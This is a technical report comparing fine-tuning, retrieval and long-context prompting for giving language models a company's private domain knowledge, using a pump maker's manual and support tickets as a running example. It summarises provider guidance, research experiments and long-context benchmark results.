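# Fine-tuning or long prompts for private domain knowledge, and the limits on fine-tuning frontier models

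## Two places to put private knowledge: the prompt and the weights

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusted during training, and on the prompt, the text sent with each request. Developers train these models mostly on public text, so even a very capable one starts with no information about a given company's service manuals, letters to customers or unwritten rules for settling warranty claims. A company that wants answers based on such material can train the model further on its own examples, which changes the weights (fine-tuning), or it can leave the weights alone and include the material in the prompt.

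A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, or of a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). Customers use it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and never hold the weights. Any paying customer can write a prompt, but fine-tuning happens on the provider's machines and only for the models the provider chooses to offer for fine-tuning.

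Suppose a maker of industrial pumps wants software that drafts replies to new customer questions. It has a service manual of about 250 pages and 3,000 past support tickets, each with a customer's question and a technician's reply.

### Tokens, the context window and the two phases of an answer

Models divide text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Providers also bill by the token. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The count for one and the same text varies from model to model, because models split text differently. The pump maker's manual comes to roughly 100,000 tokens, or 75,000 words. (The page count follows from Anthropic's *How large is the Claude API's context window*, where 200,000 tokens correspond to about 500 pages.)

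The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. For a 2026 model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill at most 922,000. Google Cloud's *Long context* gives one million as the standard window for Gemini models. The manual therefore fits easily, but the tickets probably don't, because 3,000 of them at 400 tokens each, question and reply together, come to 1.2 million.

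The model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and computes intermediate values for every token, which later steps reuse. In the second, called decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, each time assigning a probability to every possible next token, picking one and adding it to the text. A long prompt therefore delays the first word of the answer, and each additional token in the answer adds to the total time. Reasoning models also generate reasoning tokens that the user never sees, which OpenAI bills as output.

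None of this changes the weights, so the manual has to be sent again with the next customer's question. A long prompt is a request that includes the private material itself, often tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens of it. With prompt caching, providers store the model's processing of a repeated opening stretch of the prompt and reuse it in later requests, which reduces cost and delay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $0.20 per million tokens from the cache and $8 per million fresh tokens.

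A third option is retrieval, which many developers call RAG, for retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, it searches the index and puts only the best matches into the prompt. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) and Beyond* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sparse indexes, which match words, from dense ones, which turn each passage into a list of numbers and look for passages whose numbers are similar to the question's. Word matching misses synonyms, so a customer who writes that the pump "won't suck" may get no results from a manual that uses the phrase "loss of prime". Longer passages keep more context but also add more irrelevant text to the prompt.

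OpenAI's *Optimizing LLM Accuracy* separates two ways a retrieval system can fail. The search can supply the wrong passages, leaving the model without the information it needs, or the model can receive the right passages and misuse them. Further training of the model could repair only the second failure. Retrieval itself puts knowledge in the prompt, since the passages reach the model as text for a single request and the weights don't change.

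### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, the base model, on examples that the customer chooses. In supervised fine-tuning each example pairs an input with the desired output, and training adjusts the weights so that the model gives that output a higher probability. The quantity that training reduces is usually the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt x and a desired answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, it is

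loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each desired token, given the prompt and the part of the answer that comes before it. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum; one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. So training pushes hardest where the base model would have written something else.

The formula treats all tokens alike, whether they belong to a fact or to a turn of phrase. A technician's reply that opens with an apology, asks for the serial number and ends with a voltage limit trains the model on all three. Whether all three stick equally well is another matter. AWS, in AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a guide to tuning Amazon's own Nova models, warns customers that the method "will not make the model learn new facts, jargon, or recent events". (The same guide recommends it for answering questions from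 a company's knowledge base, which is hard to square with the warning.)

Providers rarely need to change all of a model's weights. Most customers of a tuning service get an adapter, a small set of added weights trained only for them while the base model stays fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Mastering Model Adaptation* (Brown, 2026), written for Google's cloud customers, explains that LoRA freezes the original weights and adds small trainable layers. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a large matrix W, and LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they contain 131,072, less than one percent as many. Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, may do better on very complex tasks, but Google Cloud notes that it costs more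 to train and to run.

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a model on scores instead of desired outputs. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a grader (a program, or another language model with a marking scheme) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The pump maker might grade a proposed diagnosis against the fault the technician eventually found. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* suggests starting with 100 to 200 examples, and trying supervised fine-tuning first if the base model scores zero every time, presumably because there are no successful answers to reinforce.

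Continued pretraining uses the developer's original training method, predicting the next token of raw text, on the customer's documents. Nobody has to write questions and answers for it, which makes it an attractive way to get a manual into the weights, but it needs a lot of text. AWS's *Preparing data for CPT on Amazon Nova 2* recommends tens of billions of tokens, and ten billion tokens is 100,000 manuals of the pump maker's size. A model can also memorise facts this way and still fail to produce them when the task changes, so AWS tells customers to plan a round of supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning afterwards. Training on raw company data can also weaken a model's general skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. AWS tries to limit this by mixing in its own training data.

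### Fine-tuning on a hosted service, step by step

With supervised fine-tuning on a hosted service, the customer mostly prepares data and checks results. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes roughly the following process.

1. **Prepare examples.** The customer writes a file in which each line contains a prompt and the answer it wants. For the pump maker, a line would be one ticket. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and advises starting with 50 good ones. A company without enough good answers can have a larger model write them and train a smaller model on the results; developers call this distillation. The customer also holds some examples back for testing.
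2. **Upload the file.** The service returns an identifier for it.
3. **Start the job.** The customer names a base model, the training file and the method, and the provider trains for several passes over the data, or epochs. This takes minutes or hours. In the sample job that OpenAI prints, a small model called GPT-4.1 nano goes through ten epochs and 1,700 tokens in about 15 minutes.
4. **Test the result.** The customer runs the tuned model and the base model on the examples it held back. A model can do well early in training and then start to memorise its examples, which is overfitting, so OpenAI saves a usable copy after each epoch and keeps the last three.
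5. **Call the tuned model.** It has a name of its own, beginning with "ft:", and otherwise takes the same requests as the base model.

Google's managed service follows much the same order, except that Brown measures the base model before tuning it. OpenAI is equally firm that customers should have their tests ready before they spend anything on training, since otherwise they can't know whether it helped.

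Providers differ widely on how many examples fine-tuning needs. Google Cloud gives a typical range of hundreds to thousands, and AWS tells users of its Nova models to plan for thousands to tens of thousands per task. The 3,000 tickets would meet any of the providers' recommendations, but their quality is less certain, and all three providers rank quality above quantity. Some of the tickets will contain wrong diagnoses or advice about parts the company has since redesigned, and the model would learn those too.

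A customer who fine-tunes a model through OpenAI's service gets a model name to call but not the weights, so they can't run the tuned model elsewhere. OpenAI keeps that model running only until it retires the base model.

### Four kinds of domain knowledge

OpenAI's accuracy guide compares fine-tuning to attending class for six months before an exam and seeing many worked examples, and prompting to bringing the textbook to the exam and looking things up. It recommends a better prompt when a model lacks information or has only outdated information, and fine-tuning when the model's format, tone or reasoning is inconsistent.

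That is a useful starting point, but "domain knowledge" covers at least four things, and the pump maker's two sources contain them in different proportions.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | In the manual | In the tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | The voltage limit of a pump's controller | Nearly all of them | Some, scattered and perhaps out of date |
| Vocabulary | Part names, fault codes | The official terms | Customers' own words for the same parts |
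| Procedures and judgement | How to replace a seal; whether a worn seal counts as a warranty claim | The written procedures | The judgement, mostly unstated |
| Output form | Length, order and tone of a reply | None | Plenty |

The third row is awkward because it covers two of the four levels into which Zhao and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia sort the questions people put to such systems. At one level, the documents spell out the reasoning needed, as a support workflow or a diagnostic manual does. At the other, nobody wrote the reasoning down, and the system has to infer it from past cases. Their example is a cloud operations team with a long history of incidents and fixes. The pump maker's fault-finding chart belongs to the first level. An experienced technician's suspicions about a rattle on cold mornings belong to the second, since no single ticket states them, though it may be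 possible to infer them from the tickets as a whole.

The other two levels concern facts. One sentence of the manual answers a question about the controller's voltage limit. A question about whether a given pump will run on a ship's power supply may need two or three passages and a small inference, and a search that finds only one passage will not be enough.

The providers' advice on vocabulary differs. AWS lists jargon among the things that supervised fine-tuning won't teach, while Google Cloud lists "domain specific semantic rules" among the things that tuning is good for. But Google Cloud's *Long context* also reports that two Gemini 1.5 models learned to translate into Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt. They did about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials.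 A prompt should therefore be able to handle a few hundred part names.

The two sources also differ in format. A ticket is already a question followed by an answer, which is the format supervised fine-tuning needs. The manual is continuous prose, so the company could put it in a prompt unchanged but would have to turn it into questions and answers before using it for that kind of training.

### Which route, and which models

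The company therefore has to compare the accuracy, cost, delay and upkeep of each method for each kind of knowledge. Upkeep can matter as much as the rest. When the voltage limit changes, the company only has to edit a file if the manual is in the prompt, but has to train the model again if it fine-tuned on the manual. The best choice may well be a mixture, since OpenAI says the methods can be stacked. The pump maker could fine-tune on its tickets for tone and judgement and use retrieval to add pages of the manual to the prompt. OpenAI advises including retrieved passages in the training examples when combining the methods this way, so that the examples match the prompts the model will receive in use.

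It also has to find out which models it may fine-tune. Some access is self-serve, open to any paying customer, and some is gated, with the provider deciding case by case. OpenAI is closing its self-serve service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, avoids the need for permission, subject to its licence, but somebody has to run it.

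Providers mostly don't offer fine-tuning for their frontier models, the most capable ones available at a given time. So the pump maker will often be comparing a smaller model fine-tuned on its tickets with a stronger one that has only the manual in its prompt.

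## Experiments in teaching new facts by fine-tuning

The most direct way to get a service manual into a model's weights is to train the model on the manual's text. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues at Microsoft tried roughly this in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), using three open-weight models of 7 billion weights each. They collected Wikipedia passages about American events from after the models' training data ended, and had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about them, on which guessing would score 25 percent. They then compared continuing the models' pretraining on the passages with leaving the weights unchanged and using retrieval.

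| Correct answers | Base model | Trained on the passages | Trained on several paraphrases of each passage | Base model with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

The design favoured retrieval because each question came from one passage, which gave the search a single right target. The models are also small and three years old, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to models a company would buy now. The direction of the gap has mostly held up, though, and later work explains it much better.

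### The reversal problem

Training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. If the pump manual contains the line "Fault code E47 indicates a worn shaft seal", training on it makes "a worn shaft seal" more probable after "Fault code E47 indicates". It does not make "E47" more probable after a sentence about a worn seal, because the code comes first in the line. The fine-tuned model may therefore answer correctly when a customer asks what E47 means, but may invent a code when a technician asks which one a worn seal produces. With the line in the prompt, the model has both halves available at once and can easily answer either question.

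A model trained on "A is B" often can't complete "B is A", a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) measured it at Google DeepMind in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and 3,600 training examples about fictional celebrities. Some celebrities appeared only with the name before the description, while others appeared in both orders, in separate examples. The test gave the model a description from the first group and offered the right name and three wrong ones.

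The untuned model scored near chance, but got nearly everything right with the whole dataset in its prompt. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, well below chance. This happened because only names from the second group had appeared at the end of training sentences, and the tuned model gave those names the highest probability whatever description came before them.

A second dataset came closer to real documents. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, replaced the words with nonsense, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. The test included reversals and simple deductions (gruds are abmes, abmes are rony, so gruds are rony). Prompting again did better overall, but this time fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because other sentences in the articles supported the same conclusion. If so, fine-tuning is more likely to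 work for a fault code that the manual mentions in a table, a fault-finding chart and a parts list than for one that appears only in a single footnote. When the articles gave only one fact about a category, both methods did poorly, and prompting hardly helped.

These tests used one model, nonsense words and multiple-choice scoring. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt because accuracy fell as the prompt grew.

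Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found the same problem with the tuning services that OpenAI and Google sold at the time, which they tested in *FineTuneBench*. One of their datasets had 150 question-and-answer pairs covering six facts, such as weight and occupation, about each of 25 made-up people. They trained for up to 30 epochs and then asked the same questions, reworded questions, and questions that needed a small inference.

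| Correct answers | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training questions | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| The same questions, reworded | 89% | 35% | 19% |
| "Is X over 150 pounds?", before and after tuning | 38%, 45% | 63%, 54% | 57%, 61% |
| "Is X heavier than Y?", before and after tuning | 37%, 30% | 35%, 29% | 34%, 39% |

The last two rows show almost no gain over a model that had no training data about these people. A company that tested its tuned model only on the training questions would still have thought the project a success.

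Changing an old fact was even harder. When Wu and colleagues taught the models new names for functions in a popular programming library, the models recited the new names almost perfectly but used them correctly in code only 6 to 18 percent of the time. A revised voltage limit is the same kind of change. The tuned models also applied facts too widely. One learned the temperature at a baseball game in September 2024 and then gave the same figure for September 2030.

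Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash did far worse when fine-tuned through Google's service, reproducing only 4 and 5 percent of the training answers about the made-up people. The DeepMind group had no such trouble teaching Gemini 1.5 Flash its invented facts, so the cause seems more likely to be overly conservative settings in Google's service than the model itself.

### Rewriting the documents before training

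If a model stores a fact in the form the training text uses, the text should present it in many forms. Ovadia's group made ten paraphrases of each passage, and accuracy rose with every paraphrase they added for all three models, though it stayed far below that of retrieval. But paraphrases that keep the order of a sentence don't solve the reversal problem. Lampinen and colleagues went further, roughly as follows.

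1. **Rewrite each sentence.** A language model receives one sentence at a time and writes rephrasings and reversals. The manual's line would yield "A worn shaft seal triggers fault code E47."
2. **Connect the documents.** The model receives the whole training set in its prompt, plus one document, and writes out everything that follows from that document in combination with the rest.
3. **Train on all of it.** The fine-tuning data consists of the original documents and the generated text. For the celebrity data it also helped to split documents into single sentences.

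This brought the tuned model up to about the level of prompting on the celebrity reversals, and it often did better than prompting on the nonsense categories. The method works because the model can draw these inferences when the documents are in its prompt. The company can have the model do that reasoning once, before training, and training then puts the results into the weights, along with any mistakes in the generated text.

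Customers of a hosted service can use this remedy, since its output can take the form of questions and answers. Wu and colleagues varied the format of the training data, for instance by masking the answer inside a statement, and none of the variants beat plain question-and-answer pairs. They did not try this remedy, since they never gave the models many different wordings of one fact.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. GPT-4 Turbo listed the important entities in each document, such as people, places and concepts, then wrote passages on how pairs and triplets of them relate in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every token of the original. The researchers continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open-weight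 model with 8 billion weights, on this text mixed with general web text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents.

| Set-up | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no training | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the 455 million synthetic tokens | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B with retrieval, no training | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on the synthetic tokens, with retrieval | 62.6% |
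| GPT-4 without the documents | 51.3% |
| GPT-4 with the right document in its prompt | 86.1% |

Training on the original 1.3 million tokens made the model perform worse than it did with no training. Training on rephrased versions of the text helped a little, but the gains slowed so much that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens. With the passages about entities, each doubling of the text added roughly the same number of points, up to 455 million tokens.

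Yang and colleagues use a simple model to explain why rewriting helps even though it adds no information. They treat documents as links between entities. One chapter of the pump manual might give the material of a seal, and another the highest temperature that material can stand. A language model trained on both chapters may learn these two links but not the third, from the seal to the temperature. The synthetic text states the third link directly. Under this explanation, accuracy is limited by the share of entity pairs that some chain of links in the source connects.

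Training gave 80 percent of the improvement that retrieval gave, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this figure for the same set-up. That is an impressive result for knowledge stored in the weights, but training is less attractive to a company choosing between the two, because retrieval was cheaper and worked better. GPT-4 with the right document in its prompt, shown in the last row of the table, beat the best version of the small model by more than 23 points.

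At the same ratio, the pump maker's manual would become 35 million tokens. AWS lets customers continue pretraining its Nova models, but it recommends a minimum dataset hundreds of times larger than that.

### Context distillation

Context distillation skips the rewriting and uses the model's own behaviour as the training target. In outline:

1. The company writes, or has a model write, a large set of questions about the manual.
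2. The base model answers each question with the manual in its prompt.
3. A copy of the model trains to give the same answers with only the question in its prompt.

The strict version matches probabilities as well as words. For each question it reduces

loss = KL( p_base(answer | manual, question) ‖ p_tuned(answer | question) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first and is zero when they agree. If the base model, with the manual in view, gives 70 percent to a worn seal and 20 percent to a loose coupling, the copy learns that spread and not just the top answer. The reversal problem goes away for any question the company thought to include, because the base model answers in both directions while it has the manual. Questions nobody included remain a gamble.

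Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tested how close ordinary training can come to prompting in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, using a model with one billion weights and SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The model got 87.7 percent right with the passage in the prompt, and 47.3 percent after a single training step on the passage, without it in the prompt. The researchers then prepared the model by training it on many passages beforehand, so that one such step would have the effect of prompting. The best variant, which confined the step to a LoRA adapter, reached 72.0 percent. This preparation also helped on reversed facts, though less than on facts in their original order.

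Customers of a hosted service can use the loose version of context distillation, because supervised fine-tuning accepts any pairs of prompt and answer. They can generate answers with the manual in the prompt, delete the manual from the examples, and upload the rest. The strict version needs a different loss. The services that Wu and colleagues used let customers set the number of epochs, the batch size and the learning rate, plus the adapter size at Google, but not the loss.

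### From a document to an adapter in one pass

Context distillation still requires a training run for every new document, which is slow for a manual that changes each quarter. Newer methods train a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes a document as input and outputs an adapter for the main model. Training the hypernetwork uses a lot of compute but happens only once, and each document then needs a single forward pass.

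In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to approximate context distillation. In a test that hides one piece of information in a long text, the adapters preserved it almost perfectly, even when the text was more than four times longer than the main model's context window. With limited computing power, the method beat ordinary context distillation on real question-answering data and used less memory and time. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) presents a variant that generates the adapter weights for all layers together instead of layer by layer.

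*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) showed this in October on DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion weights. Nobody had previously shown it on a model with more than 14 billion. The base model reads the document in chunks of up to 512 tokens, and the system records the intermediate values that each layer computes. The hypernetwork compresses each chunk's values into a small LoRA block, then joins these blocks and one general-purpose block into a single adapter, so a longer document gets a larger adapter.

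The researchers trained the system to reproduce a document word for word from the adapter alone, giving extra weight to tokens it still got wrong, which are often names and numbers. To save money, they did most of the training with five models of one to three billion parameters, then spent about three days on 64 processors fitting the result to the large model.

For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9 percent of the next tokens correctly with the adapter and 63.4 percent without it. This test is easier than it sounds because the model sees the correct text before each token. At 8,192 tokens, twice the length of the longest training document, the adapter's advantage shrank to between 0.3 and 3.1 percentage points. At 16,384 tokens, the adapter made the model much worse, and accuracy fell to between 22 and 25 percent.

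The pump maker's manual would need about 25 adapters of the size that works, plus software to pick the right one for each question, which is itself a form of retrieval. Devine and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the model can answer questions from what it has absorbed. They expect the adapter to be most useful when the document is also in the prompt, and they plan to test this.

Customers of a closed hosted model cannot use any of these methods. The methods require access to the weights, both to read the model's internal values and to install the finished adapter. The closest alternative providers sell is prompt caching, which keeps the document in the context window and does not change the model.

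### What new facts do to old ones

Teaching a model new facts can also make it lose facts it already knew. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied this with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first asked the model each question 170 times, with varying examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on separate questions.

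The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than ones it could already answer. Accuracy on the test questions peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown. From there it fell as the unknown ones sank in. Over all their runs a simple formula fitted well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of data: known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of data: unknown facts learned)

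When the training data contained only facts the base model did not know, accuracy fell from 37.5 percent at the best stopping point to 25.8 percent after 50 epochs. On questions the base model had reliably answered, it fell from 95.6 to 55.8 percent.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping early or removing the unknown facts from the data. Both would protect the old knowledge by not teaching the new facts, so neither helps a company that wants its manual in the weights. They also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The tuned model then declined over 40 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of the rest right, and that accuracy no longer fell with more training.

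Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, confirmed the effect and revised the explanation. They fine-tuned open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on held-out facts they had reliably recalled before fell by about 15 points. It didn't fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

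The 2024 paper attributed this to the model learning to produce answers that its earlier training doesn't support. If so, any unknown fact should do the same harm. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing towns and assigning them to real countries. Some towns had names spliced from real ones, like "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points for the town-like names and by at most 4 for the random identifiers.

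They explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of subject vectors, each tied to an answer. A training step on a new fact shifts the scores of an old one by

shift = learning rate × (effect on the old fact's answer) × (overlap between the two subjects)

where the overlap is the inner product of the two vectors. "Bergadena is in Greece" thus moves Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. For the pump maker, this suggests that product names resembling other companies' pumps are riskier to teach than part numbers.

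The same researchers reduced this forgetting with self-distillation. They trained the model for one epoch on known facts only and froze a copy of it. Then they trained on everything, with a penalty whenever the model's output probabilities moved away from the frozen copy's. The loss of old facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. So a model can learn new facts without forgetting many old ones. But customers of a hosted service can't add that penalty, and LoRA adapters, which most tuning services use, gave little protection on their own.

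### Skills, labels and style

In one variant, Kaplan and colleagues trained only the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and froze the rest. The model learned the question-and-answer format and kept its old facts, but it learned only 1 percent of the new ones. Teaching a model how to answer is at least partly separate from teaching it new facts, and fine-tuning has been much more successful at the former.

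Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on invented languages rather than facts. Each language was a small set of rules for building strings of symbols. The researchers gave 18 open-weight models up to 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as training data, then tested whether each model gave higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with small errors. When the test strings came from the same language, fine-tuning worked better, though prompting came close in a few models. When they came from a different language, the two methods performed the same. Prompting worked better in larger models than in smaller ones, while fine-tuning worked about equally well at every size, which is encouraging for a company that can only tune a small model.

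They found that fine-tuning had a similar advantage in teaching a label scheme. On MNLI, a standard dataset for labeling whether one sentence follows from another, the tuned models did better than prompted ones on examples unlike the training data. The researchers trust this result less because the models may have seen MNLI during pretraining.

The evidence on style comes from ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model of 1.5 billion weights on 15,000 examples of helpful replies, and the share of its answers that an automated judge preferred rose from 38.8 to 50.5 percent. They compared it with the untuned model, not with a carefully written prompt. Tuning improved the replies, but a good prompt might have improved them too.

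The pattern has exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues also taught Gemini an invented procedure for transforming formulas, a little like taking a derivative, and prompting beat fine-tuning, especially when there were few examples. A skill with only a dozen worked examples may well be better taught in the prompt. The pump maker's 3,000 tickets make a stronger case for fine-tuning.

Tuning for style can also make the model worse at using its prompt, which matters if the company plans to fine-tune on tickets and retrieve pages of the manual. Results on combining fine-tuning with retrieval conflict. In Ovadia's test of recent events, Mistral with retrieval scored 87.5 percent untuned and 81.0 percent after training on the passages. In the synthetic pretraining experiment, the trained model scored about two points higher than the untrained one when both had retrieval.

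In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) give a mathematical account of how the damage could arise. They analysed a simplified attention model that can infer a task from examples in its prompt, and tuned it to do one task without examples. When they updated all the attention weights, the model lost the ability to benefit from examples, even on the task it had trained for. When they updated only the value matrix, one of the attention layer's weight matrices, the model kept most of that ability. Also adding examples to the training prompts further improved results on the trained task but made them slightly worse on others. OpenAI's advice to put retrieved passages into the training examples follows the same logic. A pump maker that follows this advice should still check how the tuned model handles a kind of request that the tickets don't cover.

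## Placing the documents in the prompt

In most of these experiments, models answered better with the documents in the prompt than after training on them, but most of the prompts were short. The pump maker's manual is 100,000 tokens long, and the answer to a customer's question may be in one line or split across five lines on separate pages.

### How a model uses its prompt

A language model processes text in layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every token draw on the tokens before it. The token in process has a query, which is a list of numbers, and each earlier token has a key, another such list. The model compares the query with every key and gives token i the share

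wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

where q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i and d is the length of the lists. A better match gets a larger share. The layer then mixes information from the earlier tokens in those proportions. When the model is about to write a voltage limit, a strong match with the figure on page 112 lets it copy that figure into the answer.

The shares add up to one, so every extra token takes a little away from the others. Suppose the right token's exponent is 10 higher than every other token's. In a prompt of n tokens, its share is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1), or 69 percent at 10,000 tokens, 18 percent at 100,000 and 2 percent at a million.

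This calculation is simplified. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel in every layer, and training can increase the advantage. Raising it from 10 to 15 would bring the share at a million tokens back up to 77 percent, so a long prompt can still work. But longer prompts also tend to contain more passages that resemble the right one, such as the voltage limit of a different pump, and the right passage has only a small advantage over those at any length.

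### Finding one passage

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) described an early version of the problem, in which models used a passage well near the beginning or end of a long prompt but less well in the middle. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) tested 18 models on four kinds of task and still found that results got worse as the input grew. The researchers work for Chroma, which sells a retrieval database and so benefits when long prompts work poorly, as The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* points out. Others without that interest have found the same thing.

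*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models at eight prompt lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. In one test, the model must return a particular one of eight very similar items from a long conversation, word for word. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85 out of 100 at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 50 over the full range. Since the second average includes the shorter lengths, the model must have averaged about 45 beyond 128,000 tokens. But it scored 98 over the full range at learning a classification task from examples in the prompt, so length damages some abilities far more than others.

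The loss also varied by model. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 8.5 percent of its overall score when the range grew from 128,000 to a million tokens, while one version of the open-weight model GLM-4.7 lost 60.5 percent. Some of the larger losses may come from the models' limited context windows, because Huang and colleagues cut the middle out of any prompt that was too long for a model.

The May 2026 results on this test are already out of date. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported scores of 100 percent on an eight-item version with prompts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent with prompts of 512,000 to a million. Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent. The scoring may differ from that in *ATLAS*, but these figures suggest that a top model is unlikely to miss a single line in a 100,000-token manual.

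### Combining many passages

To answer a question such as "Which of our pumps can run on a 24-volt supply and handle salt water above 60 degrees?", a model must find figures in every product's section and then compare them. If it finds each fact 99 percent of the time and the question needs 30 facts, it finds all of them only 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰, assuming the misses are independent). Mistakes in the comparison would lower its accuracy further.

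Scores have held up less well on tasks that require combining information from across the prompt. In one such task, GraphWalks, the prompt is filled with a list of links between nodes, and the model must list the nodes it can reach from a given node in a set number of steps. Agentpedia, a site for developers, gives the GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5, a June 2026 model in the same class as the publicly sold Claude Fable 5. *CorpusQA* (2026) is closer to a company's needs because its questions require a whole collection of documents.

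| Task | Model | Shorter prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one of eight similar items | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3 (512K–1M) |
| Follow links through a graph | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| Follow links through a graph | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| Answer questions about a whole collection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 (128K) | 50.7 (1M) |

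The tests use different scales, so only the drop within each row is meaningful. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well over a year old, and a current model would presumably do better in the last row. But the newer models in the middle rows still lose 12 to 18 points as the prompt grows from a quarter of a million tokens to a million.

Prompt length matters less when the question is easy. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on prompts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Several models did quite well on the basic tasks, but all of them did far worse when the tasks got harder. A company that tries its long prompt on a few simple lookups will therefore learn little about how well the model answers harder questions.

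Longer prompts can also make a model more likely to invent answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) includes questions about things the documents never mention, where the model should say so. All 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate overall at the longer length, and most invented answers more often. GLM 4.5 Air's rate of invented answers, for example, rose from 3.4 to 12.4 percent. The pump maker's model could confidently give a maintenance interval for a part that doesn't exist.

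### Whole documents against retrieval

*Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes how findings have shifted over time on whether a whole document works better than a few retrieved passages. Llama 2 with retrieval and a 4,000-token window matched a version with a 16,000-token window that got the full document. Later, GPT-4 with a 32,000-token window did better on several tests with the full document than with retrieval.

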